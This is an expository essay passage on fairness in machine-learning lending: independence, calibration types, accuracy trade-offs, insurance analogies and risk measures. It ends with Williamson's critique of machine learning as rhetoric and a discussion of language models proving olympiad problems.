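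The four kinds of applicant can illustrate this too. Suppose kinds 1 and 4 arrive alternately for a while, then kinds 2 and 3, then 1 and 4 again, and so on, with each phase twice as long as the one before. Every successive pair of applicants includes exactly one woman and exactly one immigrant, so the shares of women and immigrants both settle at 1/2. But immigrant women make up half of the applicants when kinds 1 and 4 are arriving and none when kinds 2 and 3 are. Their share of all applicants so far keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 1/3.

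This can undermine a fairness criterion. Let B now be the people whom the lender flags. Women are half of all applicants and the lender flags half of all applicants, but the share of women it flags swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Independence requires comparing the overall rate with the rate for women, but the rate for women does not exist.

Missing data cause a more ordinary version of the problem. If one dataset records sex and another records immigration status, a lender may know that half of its applicants are women and half are immigrants, but the share who are immigrant women could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Derr and Williamson describe such cases with lower and upper probabilities. They speculate that their results could help researchers study intersectionality, the social sciences' term for the joint effects of attributes such as sex and race. If a lender has complete records of a finite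 population, it can calculate a frequency for every overlap that has members, and the main difficulty is that the frequency may be based on very few people.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Predictions that are random with respect to a sensitive group cannot depend on it, even if group membership helps predict the outcome. Derr and Williamson therefore expect more fairness to usually mean less accuracy.

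Take two groups of 100 applicants in which 20 and 40 people default. A perfect predictor would flag exactly those 60 people. To satisfy Independence, it would have to make at least 20 mistakes. For example, it could flag 30 people in each group, wrongly flagging ten in the first and missing ten defaulters in the second. If the law allowed the groups' flag rates to differ by 10 percentage points, ten mistakes would be enough, and if it allowed 20 points, none would be needed. Separation and Sufficiency would not require any mistakes either, because a perfect predictor already satisfies both.

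Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, derive the trade-off for ideal predictors, which use the true probabilities. The preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), describes this trade-off as a "fairness frontier", a curve that gives the smallest extra loss for each required level of fairness. The curve never falls as the requirement becomes stricter, because any rule that meets a strict requirement also meets a looser one. It is zero up to the level of fairness that the unconstrained ideal predictor already has.

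How much accuracy a lender loses by making its decisions fairer depends on how closely the outcome and the group are aligned. The loss is large if the features that indicate a likely default also reveal an applicant's group, and small if they reveal little about it. Menon and Williamson stress that this loss is inherent in the problem, whatever technique a lender uses.

They also work out the form of the best fair rule. If the lender may use the applicant's group and wants more equal flag rates, the best rule applies a separate threshold to each group, such as 19% for one and 9% for the other instead of 14% for both. If group membership is not among the features, the threshold depends on how strongly the other features suggest it.

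Höltgen and Williamson doubt that such results constrain the models people train. The ideal predictor presupposes a true distribution, which they reject. They cite *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025), in which Höltgen and Oliver trained pairs of models on three large datasets. The models in each pair differed only in whether they used the protected attribute (membership of a sensitive group). Leaving out the attribute reduced disparate impact, a measure of how unequally a model's predictions favour the groups, by 15–80%. Accuracy hardly fell and sometimes improved.

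Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the trade-off is a real, external constraint wherever groups differ. In their view, researchers who attribute it to how the problem is framed are denying a fact about the population.

The mathematical result and the experiments are compatible because Menon and Williamson compare the best possible predictors at each level of fairness, whereas Höltgen and Oliver compare trained models, which can be far from optimal. For instance, the invented classifier from the first section's table made 50 mistakes on its 200 applicants and flagged 35% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. With five more wrong flags in group 1 and five fewer in group 2, it would still make 50 mistakes but would flag 40% of each group. Independence would then hold with no loss of accuracy, but Separation would fail because the lender would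 wrongly flag 31% of the people who repaid in group 1 and 17% of those who repaid in group 2.

Poe and El Mestari are right that a constraint exists, at least for Independence. The constraint does not require a true distribution, since the minimum of 20 mistakes came from counting 200 applicants. But we can infer little from that minimum about a model that already makes 50 mistakes. Höltgen and Williamson's doubt is justified here, and a lender that claims fairness would be too costly should have to show this with models it could actually build.

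Globus-Harris and Garg note in *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity* that searching equally accurate models for a fairer one takes a lot of computation and does not easily provide guarantees about new data. Leaving out the protected attribute takes much less work, but the benefit varied so widely in Höltgen and Oliver's experiments that a lender would have to measure it on its own applicants. To do that, the lender would need a record of each applicant's group, even if the model never uses it.

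## Calibration, averages and trust in a prediction

A lender predicts a 30% risk of default for each of 100 borrowers, and 30 of them default. The forecast is calibrated overall. But the defaulters are 12 of the 60 women and 18 of the 40 men, so the default rate is 20% among women and 45% among men. The lender overestimates the women's risk by 10 percentage points and underestimates the men's by 15, and the errors cancel out across the whole group.

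Multicalibration rules out this kind of cancellation by requiring a forecast to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Noarov and Roth (2023) credit Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2018. If the collection consists of women and men, the lender has to change its forecasts to 20% and 45%, which also lowers the average squared loss from 0.21 to 0.195.

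When the forecast gave everybody the same score, it satisfied the fairness criteria of Independence and Separation but not Sufficiency. Of the three, the corrected forecast satisfies only Sufficiency.

### Which groups to check

The lender could keep correcting its forecasts. Suppose 8 of the 20 women under 30 defaulted, but only 4 of the 40 older women. A forecast of 20% is then calibrated for women as a whole but far too low for the younger women and too high for the older ones. This is the reference class problem again, and multicalibration leaves it to whoever picks the groups.

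In *On the Richness of Calibration*, Höltgen and Williamson (2023) separate the choices that go into any calibration score: whether to group people by similar predictions or similar features, how large the groups should be, whether they may overlap, and how to combine the groups' errors into one number.

These choices can change whether predictions appear calibrated. A group's calibration error is its average prediction minus its default rate, which is +0.10 for the women and −0.15 for the men. The most common score, the expected calibration error, is the average absolute error across groups formed by prediction, weighted by group size. All 100 borrowers have the same prediction, so they form one group and the score is 0. Grouping by sex gives 0.12, and taking the larger absolute error instead of the average gives 0.15.

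Höltgen and Williamson think that grouping by prediction became standard partly by historical accident. Until well into the 1970s, most research on evaluating probability forecasts came from meteorology. The evaluators had the forecasts and the weather that followed, but not the information behind each forecast. Forecasters also mostly used round numbers such as 30%, so it was easy to group days with the same forecast. A modern lender has every applicant's features and could group applicants by those instead.

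Grouping by features alone can hide a model's errors. If half the borrowers in a group default, and a model predicts 0 for every defaulter and 1 for everyone who repays, the average prediction is 0.5, which matches the default rate even though every prediction is wrong. Grouping by similar features also requires a measure of similarity, and nobody has a principled way to decide how many euros of income count as much as one year of age.

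Group size also involves a trade-off, because large groups can hide errors, as the group of 100 borrowers did, but small ones are noisy. With ten men instead of 40, chance alone would typically move the default rate by about 16 percentage points, as much as the error the lender wants to detect. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that there is no correct grouping and suggest using several.

Small changes in predictions can also break exact calibration. If the lender had predicted 29.9% for women and 30.1% for men, no decision would have changed. But grouping by prediction would separate the sexes, and the expected calibration error would rise from 0 to about 0.12. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls for rethinking the classic notion of calibration, partly for robustness, and lists calibration for more than two outcomes and for generative models among the open problems.

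### What calibration is for

In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) try to make sense of the dozens of definitions of calibration in use. They say they gave up trying to list them all, and instead ask what calibration is for. They find two main purposes: forecasts should come true in the sense they state, and people who act on a forecast should be able to correctly estimate the losses they will bear.

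Their definitions use the notion of a property, which is anything one can calculate from a probability distribution, such as its average, its most likely outcome or the best decision to take in response. They sort existing definitions into three types:

- Distribution calibration: among all cases whose forecasts share the same value of a property, the average forecast matches the actual frequency of every outcome.
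- Property calibration: among all cases for which the forecast gives a certain value of the property, the actual outcomes have that value too. If the forecasts name "repaid on time" as the most likely outcome, it must be the most common one.
- Decision calibration: for each loss in a chosen set, someone who takes the best action according to the forecasts has the average loss that the forecasts imply.

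They can differ with as few as three possible outcomes. Suppose a lender forecasts, for each of 100 borrowers, a 50% chance of repaying on time, 30% of repaying late and 20% of defaulting. It plans for each borrower to repay on time, the most likely outcome, and loses one unit for each who doesn't, so it expects to lose 50 units.

| Actual outcomes (on time / late / default) | Distribution | Property | Decision |
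|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| 50 / 10 / 40 | no | yes | yes |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | no | yes | no |

In the second row, the lender loses the 50 units it expected, even though twice as many people default as it forecast. A lender that loses more on a default than on a late payment would have been badly misled. In the third row, paying on time is still the most common outcome, but the lender loses only 30 units.

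Decision calibration averages over everyone, so it can also hold when property calibration fails. If a lender expects to lose 50 units on each of two sets of 100 borrowers, but loses 70 on the first and 30 on the second, its estimate of the total loss is right. Yet 60 people in the first set may have repaid late when paying on time was the most likely outcome in the forecasts. Distribution calibration implies both property and decision calibration, under mild conditions on the property and with losses suited to it.

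With only two outcomes, such as default and repayment, the two purposes coincide. Derr and colleagues consider lenders for whom refusing a good payer costs q and lending to a defaulter costs 1 − q, for every q from 0 to 1. Each lender should refuse everyone whose risk of default is above its q. Derr and colleagues prove that a forecast with finitely many different values is calibrated in the ordinary sense if and only if it gives every one of these lenders a correct estimate of its average loss.

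If the estimates are correct for every q, the forecasts match the default rate among all borrowers with scores up to any given level. The last step of the proof subtracts one such group from another. If the forecasts match for scores up to 20% and for scores up to 30%, and nobody has a score in between, they must also match for the borrowers at exactly 30%.

A lender can estimate its average loss correctly and still lose more than it needs to. For example, a lender with q = 0.25 that uses the original forecast of 30% for everybody refuses all 100 applicants and correctly expects an average loss of 0.175. The forecast is calibrated, but it leads the lender to turn away 48 women who would have repaid. With separate forecasts for women and men, the lender would have lent to the women and reduced its average loss to 0.145.

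Derr and colleagues also apply the three types to the Wisconsin system for predicting school dropout. Its predicted probabilities did not match graduation rates, either among students with the same score or on average within its three risk categories. But students in the "high risk" category did graduate less often than the others, so they regard the category itself as a correct prediction. Whether the school authorities could estimate their losses correctly depends on which loss they had in mind. A public claim that the system is or isn't "calibrated" therefore means little without the type of calibration.

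Derr and colleagues state their definitions in terms of a data distribution, a concept Höltgen and Williamson would rather avoid. The difference matters little here because all the examples above only count borrowers in a finite population.

### A correct premium that a member can dispute

An insurer that estimates losses correctly and charges what it expects to pay out breaks even in the long run. In *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2023) use the long history of disputes over insurance to question whether calibration amounts to fairness.

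Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 euros for each default among the 100 borrowers. Ignoring administrative costs, it breaks even if it charges everyone 300 euros, or if it charges each woman 200 euros and each man 450. Both sets of premiums are calibrated, the first for the whole pool and the second for each sex, so we cannot tell from calibration alone which is fair.

Fröhlich and Williamson link Independence to the insurance principle of solidarity, under which everyone contributes equally, and calibration to actuarial fairness, under which each person pays for their own expected losses. They connect solidarity with the rise of the welfare state. Between about 1870 and 1910, industrial accidents became so frequent that their total was predictable, even though nobody could tell who would be hurt next. Sharing the cost came to seem more sensible than blaming individuals for a lack of foresight.

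In practice, insurers have always calculated actuarial fairness for groups, although it sounds more individual. A man who has never missed a payment will not be satisfied to learn that 450 euros is correct for men as a group. In the United States, the National Organization for Women campaigned against pricing by sex on similar grounds, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating its members accordingly. A later European ruling also severely restricted pricing by sex.

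Insurers have responded by making their groups smaller and relying more on behaviour. Car insurers install devices that record how people drive, and health insurers reward customers for wearing fitness trackers. At the limit, each customer would be a group of one and pay only for their own risk. But a group of one has no informative frequency, so the insurer must still compare the customer with other people, and someone has to choose which people.

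Insurers have a strong practical argument for splitting the pool. If everyone pays 300 euros, the women may leave for a competitor that charges them 200. Only the men remain, and their premium has to rise to 450 anyway. This problem, called adverse selection, gives insurers a reason to charge people for risks that are not their fault. Fröhlich and Williamson therefore distinguish between being responsible for a risk and having to bear its cost. Compulsory insurance removes the insurers' argument because nobody can leave, so whether an insurer can afford to treat equal premiums as fair depends partly on the law.

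The comparison with lending is imperfect, because a man who pays 450 euros is insured, while an applicant with a high risk score may get no loan. If anything, that gives the applicant more reason to ask why the lender grouped them with these particular people.

### When an average hides a group

An average loss, like a calibrated forecast, can hide differences between groups. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 on one group and 0.30 on another group of equal size, while a second model has a loss of 0.22 on both. The averages are 0.20 and 0.22, so ordinary training would select the first model. Someone who looks only at the worse-off half of the applicants would prefer the second, because its loss on that half is 0.22 rather than 0.30.

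Williamson and Menon developed this alternative in *Fairness Risk Measures* (2019). They treat each group's average loss as one possible outcome of a gamble and combine these losses with a risk measure, a tool that banks use to judge how bad a portfolio's losses could be. Their main example is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst cases and lets the user choose what share of cases to include. Including 100% gives the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks, the result approaches the loss of the worst-off group.

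Under the first model above, the worst 80% of applicants are the whole second group and three-fifths of the first. Their average loss is (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.225, still worse than the second model's 0.22. The first model has the lower loss only if the share exceeds five-sixths. The method therefore replaces a vague demand for fairness with a number that the lender has to choose and can be asked to defend. It also works for sensitive attributes with many values, and it keeps training tractable, because the new objective is convex whenever each group's loss is.

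The figure of 0.225 is also the highest average loss the first model could have if the mix of groups among future applicants changed, provided neither group made up more than 62.5% of them. This connects fairness to imprecise probability, since the lender is preparing for a range of possible populations. The group's *Publications* list includes two later papers by Fröhlich and Williamson on the general link between risk measures and upper probabilities. One of them tailors the measure to rare, very large losses.

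Focusing on the worst-off is better than demanding equal losses. Among the 100 borrowers at the start of this section, the corrected forecasts have an average squared loss of 0.16 for women and about 0.25 for men, because the men's 45% default rate leaves more uncertainty than the women's 20% rate. Without more informative features, the lender could equalise the losses only by making its forecasts for women worse, which would not lower the conditional value at risk.

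Neither approach measures the direction of the errors, however. Both groups could have a loss of 0.22 while the lender wrongly refuses people in one and wrongly lends to people in the other. The lender would still need to examine the two kinds of error separately.

### Machine learning as persuasion

A lender can choose its groups, type of calibration and risk measure and still give an applicant little reason to believe her score. *The Rhetoric of Machine Learning* (Williamson, 2024), a talk at a symposium on persuasive algorithms, treats the whole process from data to decision as an argument that needs warrants at every step. Williamson uses "rhetoric" to mean argument intended to persuade, and he thinks machine learning is rhetorical even in its simplest forms, because people give it a task and then let its results persuade them. Its practitioners deny this by calling it "objective" or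 "data-driven".

Williamson starts by describing data, which practitioners mostly take as given, as the product of a process. For a lender, that process includes the loan officers who decided whom to accept, the definition of default, and the clerks or software that recorded each payment. He argues that without knowing those steps, we have only a string of bits with no "intrinsic structure" to discover.

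The argument for trusting a prediction usually starts from a score on a benchmark, a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods. Williamson considers such a score weak grounds for trust. Researchers presume that the benchmark is representative, usually judge only predictive accuracy, and often build benchmarks from whatever data were easy to obtain. A good score shows that one method beat another on the same data, which is useful to an engineer. It is much less useful to a loan applicant, because her lender may define default differently and serve different people.

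He also objects to two phrases that he calls spells. Saying that data are "drawn i.i.d." lets people avoid examining how the data were collected, and saying that a person "has a probability" of some outcome lets them avoid explaining how a frequency in a group applies to its members. If half the people at a conference are vegetarian, he says, one can conclude "nothing" about him.

That claim is too strong. A caterer who knew only that figure could sensibly prepare equal numbers of both meals, and would have some basis for betting on any one guest. But the plan works for the group, and a guest who gets the wrong meal can fairly complain if nobody asked what he eats. Williamson notes that he would probably hedge more in a purely written work.

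Williamson sees technology as delegation, and his view of responsibility follows from this. In an example he borrows from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a town that wants drivers to slow down delegates the job to a speed bump. The town remains responsible for the bump. Similarly, a lender that delegates refusals to a model remains responsible for them, so it can't answer a complaint by saying that the algorithm decided.

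Williamson's later paper *The rhetoric of machine learning* (2026) extends the argument to a business model he calls "manipulation as a service", a play on "software as a service", in which software is rented out instead of sold. An advertising platform, for example, can use machine learning to predict which message will move which user, and sell that influence to whoever pays. This persuades the people the predictions are about, whereas a credit score persuades the lender.

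In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum distinguish manipulation from persuasion and argue that the main harm of online manipulation is its threat to people's autonomy. On their account, manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An advert that openly gives reasons to buy a product would not be manipulative, however well the platform had targeted it.

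In the 2024 talk, Williamson proposes that people who build or use machine learning should:

- treat data as a process, keep a record of each step and pass it on;
- document what kind of randomness they assume, and be wary of convenience samples;
- work seriously on how to get from a group back to an individual;
- move on from benchmarks that reduce everything to one number;
- care less about new methods and more about the results of using them;
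- supply opaque systems with data sheets and manuals, as engineers do for other components;
- stop using phrases such as "data-driven" and "drawn i.i.d. from an unknown distribution";
- regard technology as delegation, and leave room for people to disagree with its results.

A lender could adopt most of these now. It could publish how it defines default, which applicants its records leave out and how well its forecasts did in each group, and it could let applicants challenge a refusal. But no known procedure gets from the group back to the individual. Williamson describes the mathematical theories that go beyond probability as promising but not yet practical.

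### Autocomplete and a checked proof

Williamson extends his criticism to large language models, though later developments have made this part of the talk partly outdated. He describes such a model as a probability distribution over text whose outputs are the most likely ones, "a fancy version of autocomplete", and calls the result a cliché generator. He also says these models offer almost no warrants, because users cannot learn which texts an answer draws on.

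In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The contest sets new problems every year and requires full proofs, so stock phrases would not have been enough.

The mistake was to infer what a model's text could contain from how the model produces it. A system can choose each word by sampling from a distribution and still produce a new proof, since the distribution depends on everything written so far and on how developers trained the model. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, so the distribution reflects more than how often phrases occurred in old texts. The "autocomplete" phrase comes from the 2024 talk. It does not appear in the abstract of the 2026 paper, where the objection is to the idea that machine learning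 is a neutral way to build "world models" from data.

The point about warrants is stronger, but computer-checked proofs limit its scope. Some AI systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write proofs in Lean, which checks every step against fixed logical rules. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. Once they have, the checked proof is sufficient warrant for the result, whatever data the model learned from.

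No program can check a borrower's predicted 30% risk of default line by line, and no single outcome can refute it. Any reason to trust the prediction has to come from how the lender made its records, which groups it compared the borrower with, and how its earlier forecasts for those groups turned out.
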